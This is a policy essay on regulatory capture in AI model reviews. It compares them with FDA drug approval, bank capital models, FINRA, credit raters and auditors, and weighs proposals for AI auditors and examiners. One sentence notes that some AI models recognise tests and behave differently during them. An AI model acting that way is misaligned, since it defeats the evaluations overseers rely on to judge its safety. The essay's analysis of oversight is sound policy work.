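The president's June order on reviewing new models is a good place to apply Carpenter and Moss's test because both the leaked draft and the final text are public.

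| Requirement | What the public record shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An account of the public interest | The order aims at both security and innovation, and no statute ranks them | How long testers need to find serious hazards |
| A shift away from it | The longest review fell from 90 days to 30 | Whether officials would have ended short reviews early |
| Industry's intent and action | Industry objected to the length, and unnamed sources reported calls against the draft | Notes of the calls, and who first proposed 30 days |

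One possible account of the public interest is that a review should last long enough for testers to find a serious hazard. Evidence could prove that account wrong, as the test requires. Suppose testers could finish nine models out of ten in 20 days but needed 60 for the tenth. Officials could have released the nine after 20 days under either version, since both set only a maximum length. The cut would then have affected only the tenth review, ending it after 30 days, halfway through, and the public would have been worse off.

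But agencies often use all the time they have. If officials would have held every model for the full 90 days, the cut saved 60 days on each of the ten. Delays affect the public as well as the companies, because defenders also use new models to find and fix security holes. So whether the change moved policy away from the public interest depends on how the testing office works, and the government has published neither its framework nor the office's recent findings.

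The evidence about industry's role is stronger, though it has gaps. The reported calls concerned the order as a whole, and nobody has shown that any caller asked for 30 days. Trump might also have shortened the review even if nobody had called.

Intent is even harder to establish. Carpenter and Moss require that an industry "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. An executive who sincerely believes that faster releases keep America safe does not meet that standard, even if the belief also benefits the company.

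The change is therefore a plausible but unproven case of capture. If it was capture, it was probably weak, since a voluntary 30-day review is likely to be better than none. The test also favours secretive governments, because capture is hardest to prove when influence is most private, as in unrecorded calls. Buchanan and Keohane's presumption against institutions that withhold information partly corrects this bias. Under it, officials who won't explain why they chose 30 days don't get the benefit of the doubt, even though they may be innocent of capture.

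The European change to discrimination comes closer to meeting the test. The AI Act's stated aims include a high level of protection for fundamental rights, so a statute provides the account of the public interest that the American order lacks. The published drafts show the change, and the companies' papers show that they asked for it, so only the chairs' reason for it is missing.

### Three rival readings of the companies' motives

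Some critics think AI companies want regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out. Dickinson argues that officials cannot gather enough information about a fast-moving technology, so they turn to the largest firms, which then shape the rules meant to constrain them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, says alarm about AI's harms makes lawmakers favour controls, which industry lobbyists can then bend. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and media companies, could also capture a central AI regulator.

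The first version of this argument does not fit the state frontier laws well, because their heaviest duties apply only to large developers and a start-up escapes most of them. The argument has more force against rules that would apply to every developer or require a licence before release. Dickinson prefers to rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence. Carpenter and Moss warn against moving from a suspicion of capture straight to deregulation, because weak capture is a reason to repair a rule.

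By contrast, Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, suspect that companies use safety work to prevent binding rules. On their account, companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but also call the science of testing too young for detailed law. More research then makes the voluntary system look more respectable, which makes it easier to delay legislation. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of California's SB 1047 that the newness of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

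AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* finds a similar pattern. Companies supported a government testing programme led by industry expertise, and then much of the industry fought SB 1047's binding requirements.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail, and a company can run a useful test for selfish reasons. Amodei's argument was not necessarily a pretext either, because a law that fixed a bad test in place could do harm. One check is whether a company's objection disappears as the science improves. Anthropic has since supported California's SB 53 and the compulsory audits in Illinois, which counts against the suspicion in its case. But the state laws that passed mostly required what the leading companies were already doing, as one would expect from Yew and Judge's account.

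A third group doubts that companies agree enough to capture policymakers. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill. Both supported the May order, while the heads of Meta and xAI reportedly lobbied against it. These disputes make it misleading to talk about what "the industry" wants.

Rival companies check one another only where they disagree, and in May no leading company was pressing for a compulsory review. Disagreement doesn't rule out capture either. If officials shorten a review because one group of companies lobbied harder than another, the policy is still captured, even if the other group wanted a longer one.

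## How does drug regulation handle industry's part in its own rules?

Drug companies in the United States negotiate the budget and deadlines of their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and help write the technical standards for their own trials. This could allow regulatory capture, but the FDA still rejects some of their drugs. In November 2026 it rejected a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics, according to BioSpace's *FDA names new temp leader, Summit rebounds from rejection*.

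### Companies run the trials and the FDA decides

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first show the FDA that the medicine is safe and effective. The company designs, runs and pays for the trials, but the FDA sets the standard of proof. Since the 1960s that has usually meant two main trials, with exceptions for cases such as rare diseases. Marty Makary, the commissioner until May 2026, said the agency would begin to require only one.

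The company submits its trial data, and FDA reviewers reanalyse them from scratch. Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard Medical School, explained in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions* that they do this so that the company's presentation of its findings doesn't sway them. The agency then approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", which refuses it for now and gives the reasons.

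At the start, a drug company knows far more about its product than the FDA does, just as an AI developer knows more about its model than officials do. But a drug company can't sell its drug without giving the FDA its data, while an AI developer can decline the federal review and release its model anyway. FDA reviewers also see applications from competing companies, which helps them judge each new claim.

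### Negotiating the fees

For two decades critics complained that the FDA was too slow, and Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agrees to performance goals (Holland & Knight, *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization*, 2026). The main goal is to decide 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months. For "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, the goal is six months.

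In 2008 fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. Fees from drug companies, including makers of generics, now pay for roughly two-thirds of its whole human drug programme. The power to collect them expires every five years, and the current renewal, the seventh, shows how the two sides settle the terms:

1. The FDA held an opening public meeting on 14 July 2025.
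2. From November 2025 to May 2026, FDA staff negotiated with industry in groups on subjects such as finance, manufacturing and safety after approval. BIO, a biotechnology trade body, calls itself "a lead industry negotiator" in AZBio's *FDA Takes The Next Step In The PDUFA VIII Process*.
3. Over the same period, the FDA held separate meetings with patient and consumer groups and passed their views on to the industry negotiators.
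4. In August 2026 the FDA published the proposed "commitment letter", which sets out its promises. It held a public meeting on 16 September and took comments until 16 October.
5. The FDA must send the letter and its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Congress then has until 30 September 2027 to pass a new law.

The FDA publishes minutes of both sets of meetings, so outsiders can see how uneven they were. Its *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry up to early January 2026 and three with everyone else. In the industry sessions, the two sides edited the letter together. The minutes typically record that industry proposed a revision to a passage and that the FDA agreed. They show who asked for the change, but not always the new wording.

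Patient and consumer groups had no comparable part in the drafting. At their last meeting, after the negotiations had closed, they asked for short sessions explaining the technical content and asked whether the FDA would publish its proposed changes to the statute as well as the letter. The FDA minutes record only that the agency would consider both requests. The process is more open than the White House's work on its AI framework, but it is still a negotiation between the FDA and industry, with other groups consulted separately.

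Congress has the final say but limited room to use it. Holland & Knight calls the renewal a bill that Congress "must pass", because without it the FDA would lose critical funding. Members can amend the package and attach other reforms, but they can hardly reject it. This gives whoever negotiates the first draft more influence than the drafter of an ordinary bill.

Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, defended the fees in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, saying the money pays for more reviewers and timely reviews but "does not buy yes". A company owes its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The fees still put a more general pressure on the agency. If it often missed its deadlines, it would face dissatisfied companies at the next negotiation, and those companies supply most of its drug budget.

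The proposed letter doesn't look like a clear win for industry. It keeps the current review deadlines, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*, and some of its changes, such as encouraging companies to run early trials in the United States, come from the Trump administration's priorities. Companies would get extra meetings about manufacturing problems, which often delay drugs with good trial results.

Industry credits the system with much faster reviews. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that the average review took more than 29 months in 1992, while the median approval now takes 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs. The Chamber represents companies that benefit from faster reviews, and its figures can't separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the extra staff. The current medians do match the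 ten-month and six-month deadlines, because for most novel drugs the clock now starts after a 60-day check of the application.

### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, who devised the three-part test for capture with David Moss, has studied whether the FDA makes worse decisions when a deadline is close. In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 per cent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the maker had to withdraw the drug or add a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, to its label.

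The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Its deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before a deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That July, Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others.

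These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few cases, a few missing warnings can change the result a lot, and here they reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three. The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently. Throckmorton said the vast majority of drugs fell near a deadline, but only 28 per cent of those in Carpenter's corrected data did.

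Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first showed that deadlines affect when the FDA decides. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month, when the deadline falls, was eight times the rate in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen by a factor of nearly twelve. There was no such peak before 1992.

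They then looked at 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with the others. Data on advisory committee meetings led them to suspect that the problem arose in the final stage of a review, when staff settle the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks.

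One objection is that drugs reviewers already doubt take longer to review, so approval near the deadline may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. Carpenter and colleagues partly answered this by comparing these drugs with ones the FDA had approved at the same point in a review before deadlines existed, and the link remained. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply to the 2012 paper, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected errors in the data and allowed for other factors, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter had a published finding to defend.

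There is strong evidence that deadlines change when regulators make decisions, but the evidence that they have made drugs more dangerous is disputed. Even if deadlines do some harm, their net effect could be good because faster approval gets useful drugs to patients sooner.

In July 2025 the FDA began a voucher programme that aimed to shorten some drug reviews to one or two months. Kesselheim asked "what kind of corners" the agency would cut to do that. The FDA shelved the programme in November 2026, according to RAPS's *This Week*.

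Deadlines are riskier in AI policy than in drug regulation. An FDA reviewer who still has doubts on the last day can refuse the application, and the agency's commitments allow it to miss the deadline for one application in ten. Under the June order, a developer may share its model once the 30-day review ends, even if the testers still have doubts.

### Who advises the FDA

For difficult decisions the FDA can call on advisory committees, groups of outside experts who discuss the evidence in public and vote. It usually follows their advice but doesn't have to. In July 2025 a committee voted 10–1 that two companies had not shown that the antipsychotic Rexulti worked for post-traumatic stress disorder, and two months later the FDA rejected the application.

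Experts on a disease have often worked for companies that make drugs for it. Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of a favourable vote were 1.49 times as high for members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review as for members with no ties. They were nearly five times as high for members who sat on that company's advisory boards and no competitor's. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias.

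If members without ties voted for the company 60 per cent of the time, these odds would mean that members tied only to that company did so about 69 per cent of the time, and those on its advisory boards about 88 per cent. These are associations, and a company may recruit advisers who already think well of its drug. Still, the pattern suggests that an expert who has worked for several AI laboratories may be a safer adviser than one who has worked for only one.

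Conflicts of interest affect committee decisions less than they affect individual votes. A member who favours the company 69 per cent of the time instead of 60 adds one extra favourable vote in about every eleven questions, which seldom changes a majority. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes research that reached a similar conclusion about outcomes.

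The FDA has paid less attention to the members who speak for patients and consumers. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that 38 per cent of 234 committee meetings between 2013 and 2022 included such a representative who was active in a group funded by drug companies. At 11 per cent of the meetings, the funders included the maker of the drug under review. The study did not measure whether these ties affected votes, but it shows that including representatives of the public doesn't guarantee their independence from industry. The same problem could arise with the research grants AI companies offer to policy groups.

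Committees can also fail because the agency ignores them. *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran*, prepared for a House hearing on renewing the fees, describes how the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 despite its committee's concerns. A congressional staff investigation later found that the FDA and the manufacturer, Biogen, had jointly prepared the committee's briefing document. The committee had met in public, so its objections were already on the public record when the FDA approved the drug.

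### Changes since 2025

In April 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced that the agency would limit company employees' service on its committees to reduce industry influence. A senior FDA official, speaking anonymously in RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, called this "insulting" because industry members already could not vote and the administration had laid off the staff who checked for conflicts of interest.

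BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the committees met seven times in 2025, down from an average of 12 times a year from 2021 to 2024, and that the FDA went against the vote in three of the seven. The FDA had gone against the vote 16 per cent of the time between 2020 and 2024. In September 2025, the head of its drug centre said he would like to stop using committees for individual drugs, and the FDA began to publish refusal letters as it sent them.

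Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, argued in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that the letters were no substitute for committee meetings, because they explain decisions the FDA has already made, while the meetings invite comment before it decides. Companies shared some of the critics' complaints. According to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*, Makary and another senior official announced new policies in journal editorials and on social media instead of publishing drafts for comment, and biotechnology firms reported that the agency had reversed earlier guidance.

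No FDA advisory committee considered a drug application for nine months, until one reviewed two cancer drugs on 30 April 2026. In Manalac's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, Grossman pointed out that people who think the FDA got a decision wrong can often turn to a public record, in many cases the committee's transcript. In July another panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, despite little evidence that they were safe or worked. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest beforehand. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) called the recommendation a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda.

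In September the agency, under an acting commissioner, began a national search for new experts and consumer representatives for its advisory committees. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) notes that it is unclear how often the FDA will use the committees. The decline happened while the user-fee law and its published minutes stayed in place, so a well-designed negotiation with industry does not protect an agency from its political leaders.

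### Writing standards together

Many of the technical standards for drug testing come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and companies write guidelines together. Regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded it in 1990 because different national rules forced companies to repeat tests. Its guidelines cover matters such as how to conduct trials and lay out applications.

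A working group of experts from regulators and industry first drafts a technical document and seeks consensus on it. The regulators then approve a draft guideline and consult the public in their own countries or regions. If an industry expert led the drafting, a regulator takes over before the group considers the comments. Finally, the regulators adopt the guideline and each applies it under its own law.

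In 2015 the ICH became an association under Swiss law, admitted more countries' regulators and wrote into its rules that only regulators can adopt a guideline. Companies kept their seats and still help with the drafting, so regulators can use their knowledge. The weakness of this arrangement is that patient and consumer groups are not members, so they usually comment on a text that regulators and companies have already agreed on.

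Under the White House accord, the six companies are to agree on safety standards among themselves. An ICH for AI would let the companies' engineers draft the standards but leave adoption to bodies such as NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute. Those bodies would need enough experts of their own to reject a draft, and it is doubtful that the small American testing office has them.

### What AI policy could borrow

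Publishing minutes would be the easiest practice to copy. Drug companies guard their secrets too, yet the FDA can publish the date and subject of each meeting and say which side proposed a change. The White House could have done the same for its August framework without revealing any hacking tests.

Access to data would take more work. To come closest to an FDA reviewer's analysis, government testers would need the full records of a developer's own tests, including every step an agent took, rather than the developer's summary. They would also need to run the model without its safeguards.

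The right to refuse matters most, along with who bears the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model, but officials would have to show an imminent risk. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, so unresolved doubt counts against the company. Applying the drug rule to AI would give testers much more power over a model like the one with a disputed one-in-twenty chance of contributing to an attack. It would also revive the old complaint against the FDA that people wait longer for useful products when officials are too cautious.

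Fees could pay for the testing. If five developers split the cost of an office funded like Britain's, at about $80 million a year, each would owe $16 million a year, a tiny sum for companies of their size. But drug fees work partly because no company can sell a new medicine without going through the FDA. If AI reviews stayed voluntary, a developer that disliked its results could leave, and the office would lose a fifth of its income. Congress would need to make the fees compulsory before relying on them.

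Parts of drug regulation are much harder to copy for AI because a tablet has the same ingredients five years after approval, whereas a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its filters within days of a review. Regulators would have to decide which changes require a new review, and the developer would know more than they did about each change's effects.

Drug reviewers can also rely on trial methods that companies and regulators have refined for decades. Reviewers still argue about these methods, as the committee did in April over whether a cancer drug had to show that patients lived longer, but companies and regulators both know how to interpret the result of a randomised trial. AI testers have no agreed way to measure some of the worst risks, such as loss of control, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. An official who refused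 a model would therefore often have to rely on contested evidence, which would make it easier for companies to lobby against the decision and for a hostile administration to abuse the power to refuse.

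## How does financial regulation handle rules that banks help to write?

Drug companies must submit their data to a regulator that rechecks it from the beginning, whereas financial regulators rely much more on the industry. Legislators have used text written by banks, and brokers run the body that disciplines brokers. Banks have calculated the riskiness of their own loans, and investors rely on auditors and credit raters paid by the companies they assess. AI companies are now offering versions of most of these arrangements, so the failures in finance and the fixes that followed are useful precedents.

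### Citigroup's seventy lines

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the 2008 crash, included a "swaps push-out rule". Swaps are derivative contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a share price. The rule required banks to move some kinds of swap trading into separate affiliates that could not draw on deposit insurance or emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, as the National Law Review explains. Swaps on interest rates, currencies and gold could stay in the bank. Marcus Stanley of Americans for Financial Reform, which defended the rule, told reporters that it made Wall Street fund its derivatives trading with private money, according to WGBH's *When Lobbyists Literally Write the Bill* (2013).

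In May 2013 the House Financial Services Committee approved a bill to undo most of the rule, over the Treasury's objections. A *New York Times* report, quoted in Project Syndicate's *Why Let a Bank Write U.S. Financial Reform Legislation*, found that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Legislators had copied two crucial paragraphs, changing two words to make them plural. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), reporters had the bank's draft by the time the full House passed the bill at the end of October.

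The Senate never voted on that bill. Its substance came back in December 2014, between the election and the new Congress, as a rider on a $1.1 trillion government funding bill. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican, made a last attempt to remove it, according to American Banker's *Battle over Swaps Repeal Continues as TRIA Extension Falters*. The spending bill passed with the rider intact, by 219–206 in the House and 56–40 in the Senate. The push-out rule survived only for certain swaps tied to bundled debt (Cleary Gottlieb's *Pres. Obama Signs Bill Enacting Significant Amendments to Swaps Push-Out Requirements* (2014)). Retirement Income Journal's *Watchdog group decries change in swaps regulation* reported that four banks, including Citigroup, held 90 per cent of the custom swaps market and had lobbied for the change for almost two years.

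This looks like capture, but it is less clear whether the rule was a good one. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, had opposed it in 2010 because he thought it would make the financial system less stable. In *Senate Approves Appropriations Bill Amending Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2014), the Center for Financial Stability called it arguably the worst provision in the act and complained that nobody had produced evidence for it. If Bernanke and the Center were right, Citigroup's lawyers helped to remove a bad rule. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence of the bank's intent and action is unusually good, but the public interest remains in dispute.

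The case also counts against the view that disclosure is enough. Everyone who followed the subject knew who had written the text a year and a half before it became law. But when it came to a vote, it was a rider on a spending bill, and legislators who disliked it had to weigh it against a government shutdown. Knowing who wrote a clause helps most when legislators can vote on it separately, and an AI preemption clause could also be attached to a spending bill.

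### Brokers who police brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Zuckerberg reportedly did not want copied for AI, is a private non-profit corporation. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers handle customers' money, inspects its members, and fines or expels those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and normally must approve its new rules after public comment. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC.

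The industry supplies the detailed knowledge and pays the costs, and a public body makes the final decision. The courts have recently tested whether the public body really has the final say. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel, argued that a private body had no right to do so. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington found that Alpine would probably win on one point, because government may not hand power to a private body unless an accountable agency can approve, reject or change what that body does, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. FINRA's expulsions took effect at once, so a firm could be out of business before the SEC had read its appeal. The court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

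A dissenting judge wanted to go further, because the SEC doesn't control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings either (Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, after the Justice Department called it an "especially poor vehicle" for the constitutional questions (Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). FINRA then proposed changing its expulsion rules to match the ruling (FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*).

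The September accord has the companies meet and agree on standards, as FINRA's members once did informally, but no law requires them to join and no agency approves the result. An AI version of FINRA would need a law requiring membership and an agency to approve its rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, from one-office brokers to the largest Wall Street firms, and they often want different things. A body for frontier AI would have five or six, so three allies could be a majority. Its supervisor would have to be able to read a proposed rule and spot what was missing, and the SEC has far more staff for that than CAISI does.

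### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators demand more of it for riskier loans, so someone has to judge how risky each loan is. The first international agreement on the subject, Basel I, used crude categories that treated loans to strong and weak companies alike. Basel II (2004) let banks use their own models, once a supervisor had approved them, to estimate risks such as the chance that a borrower would default. The reasoning was that banks knew their borrowers far better than officials did.

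A lower estimate of the chance of default saves the bank money. For €100 million of company loans that each have a 2 per cent chance of default in a year, Basel II's formula requires about €9.2 million of capital, under typical assumptions about the length of the loans and the losses on default. If the bank's model puts the chance at 1 per cent, the requirement drops to about €7.4 million.

Germany introduced model-based regulation in 2007, and banks moved to it at different times, so researchers could compare loans under the old and new methods. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that the banks with the most to gain underreported it more. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues put the gap between estimated and actual default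 rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. They also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their models understated, which suggests that loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the models estimated.

The estimates were lowest where banks gained most from a low estimate. An innocent explanation is that the models relied on data from calm years before a financial crisis, but that would explain only why the estimates were too low, not this pattern. Supervisors had approved these models, so approval at the start did not prevent the bias.

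The state frontier laws similarly have each large AI developer set its own danger thresholds and assess its own models against them. Banks' estimates are at least tested regularly. If a bank expects 100 of its 10,000 loans to fail and 200 do, the mistake is plain within a year. The disputed model in the discussion of the AI bills had either a one-in-twenty or a one-in-two-hundred chance of contributing to a catastrophe, depending on whose estimate was right. A year without an attack would have a 95 per cent chance on the first estimate and a 99.5 per cent chance on the second, so officials would learn almost nothing from it about who was right. A developer that underestimates its own risks could therefore go uncorrected for much longer than a German bank.

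American regulators have largely given up on letting banks model their own credit risk. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a joint proposal with two other agencies, would remove internal models for credit and operational risk. For trading risk, banks would use a standard method by default and could use their own models only if a supervisor approved them for each trading desk (Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026)).

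Taking risk measurement away from banks did not make the rules stricter overall. The Fed's 2023 plan would have raised big banks' capital requirements by about 20 per cent, whereas the agencies estimate that the 2026 version would cut them by about 4.8 per cent (The Spokesman-Review's *Banks to make final push on capital rule changes*). Trade groups calculated that the eight largest banks would need only 2.7 per cent less capital, about $22 billion, including related changes. Fed governor Michael Barr, who led the 2023 effort, counted a wider set of changes and estimated a cut of nearly 6 per cent, or $60 billion (National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*).

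The most unusual contact in this process came in early April, during the public consultation, when the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, met the heads of large banks and urged them to support the plans and stop asking for exceptions (Bloomberg's *Fed’s Bowman Cautions Wall Street CEOs Against Capital Gripes* (2026)). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sued in September, claiming that such private talks during a live rulemaking broke federal law (Price and Schroeder (2026), *Washington nonprofit Better Markets sues Federal Reserve over capital rule overhaul*). The Fed answered that the suit is premature because the rules are still pending (Perera (2026), *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). Better Markets may well lose, because the statute explicitly bans private contacts only in formal, trial-like proceedings,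 and this is not one. Bowman has told a House committee that she expects to finish the rules shortly (Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*).

Even a losing suit shows a difference from AI policy. The bank rules had a published draft, a comment period and a public file, so a private meeting stood out as irregular. The June order on AI models told agencies to work out the review framework with developers. There was no public process, so nobody could complain that the private meetings had bypassed one.

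### Raters, auditors and the client's money

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for these grades until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. The change mattered more as regulators wrote ratings into their rules, for instance by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Before 2008 a few investment banks put together most mortgage securities, and they could switch agencies if one was too strict. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, reported that agencies later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006.

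The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, so fees were not the only cause. But an agency has little reason to question a lenient model when its customers like the ratings it produces.

The Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and created an SEC office to examine the rating agencies every year. The Senate had also voted for a stronger proposal from Senator Al Franken, under which a public board would choose the agency that rated each new structured-finance security. The final law called for a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the scheme. Borrowers mostly still choose and pay the agencies that rate them. This is a discouraging precedent for Anthropic's June suggestion of assigning AI evaluators at random.

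Company auditors had a similar problem, most notoriously at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was judging accounts that it had helped to design. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. The case is more worrying than that, because Enron's $52 million was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, though it mattered greatly to the Houston office and the partners who ran the account. An AI evaluator with only five possible clients would be far more exposed.

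Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and put an independent committee of the client's board in charge of hiring them, though the client still pays them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and punishes them for violations. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its standards. Public companies and brokers must pay the fees that fund the PCAOB, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't cut its budget.

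In 2026 the PCAOB is easing its supervision. In June its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans for inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system for controlling quality (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The same month the board proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate that system (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). The board also planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

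The latest inspection reports on the six largest audit firms show better results (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*), which gives the board some reason to relax. But inspectors find out whether a good system on paper produces good audits by checking the files, and with fewer checks it will be harder to notice if the improvement stops.

### Examiners with a desk at the bank

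Regulators also station their own staff inside the largest banks. These examiners don't work for the bank and can see its internal documents all year, which deals with the main objections to a paid auditor. But they are vulnerable to the cultural capture that Kwak described. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and staff told him that examiners deferred to the banks. One staff member said that within three weeks of starting the job they had seen capture set in.

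In 2012, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, whom it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She had secretly recorded her meetings, and two years later journalists published excerpts in which her colleagues hesitate to press the bank about a deal they had doubts about. Segarra believed she lost her job for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed rejected her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

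The usual remedies for regulatory capture are to rotate examiners between banks and to delay their moves into the industry. Since 2004, federal law has barred senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after leaving the regulator. Rotation also leaves banks with examiners who know less about them. Capture doesn't explain every failure. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, supervisors had issued it 31 warnings that were still unresolved, and the Fed's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed.

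No government keeps permanent examiners inside an AI laboratory. Such examiners could see how staff use a model in the months before its release, which the federal review mostly misses. Because there are so few laboratories, officials could also rotate every examiner through several of them. Bias among FDA advisers appeared when they had ties to only one company, which suggests that rotation would help examiners stay impartial.

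### What can an AI auditor certify?

AI developers currently choose their own evaluators and often pay them. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators and would gain from wider auditing, acknowledge that evaluators are in a weak position. Evaluators depend on a developer's goodwill for access, work under confidential contracts, and seldom get more than a few weeks with a model before its release. Developers can influence when the work is done, what it covers, and whether anyone publishes it.

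At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the accord's six signatories set themselves deadlines. Each company is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The commitment sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). It also does not specify what the auditor may see, who may not serve as one, or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings. A company could meet it by signing a contract for two weeks' work on 31 December. Sarbanes-Oxley and the PCAOB's standards settle most of these questions for audits of company accounts.

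| | Company auditor | Credit rater | AI evaluator under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires it | An independent committee of the client's board | The borrower or the bank selling the security | The laboratory |
| What it measures against | Published accounting rules | Its own model of default | The laboratory's intentions for its controls |
| Who inspects it | The PCAOB | The SEC, since Dodd-Frank | Nobody |
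| What the public sees | A signed opinion every year | The rating | Whatever the laboratory releases |

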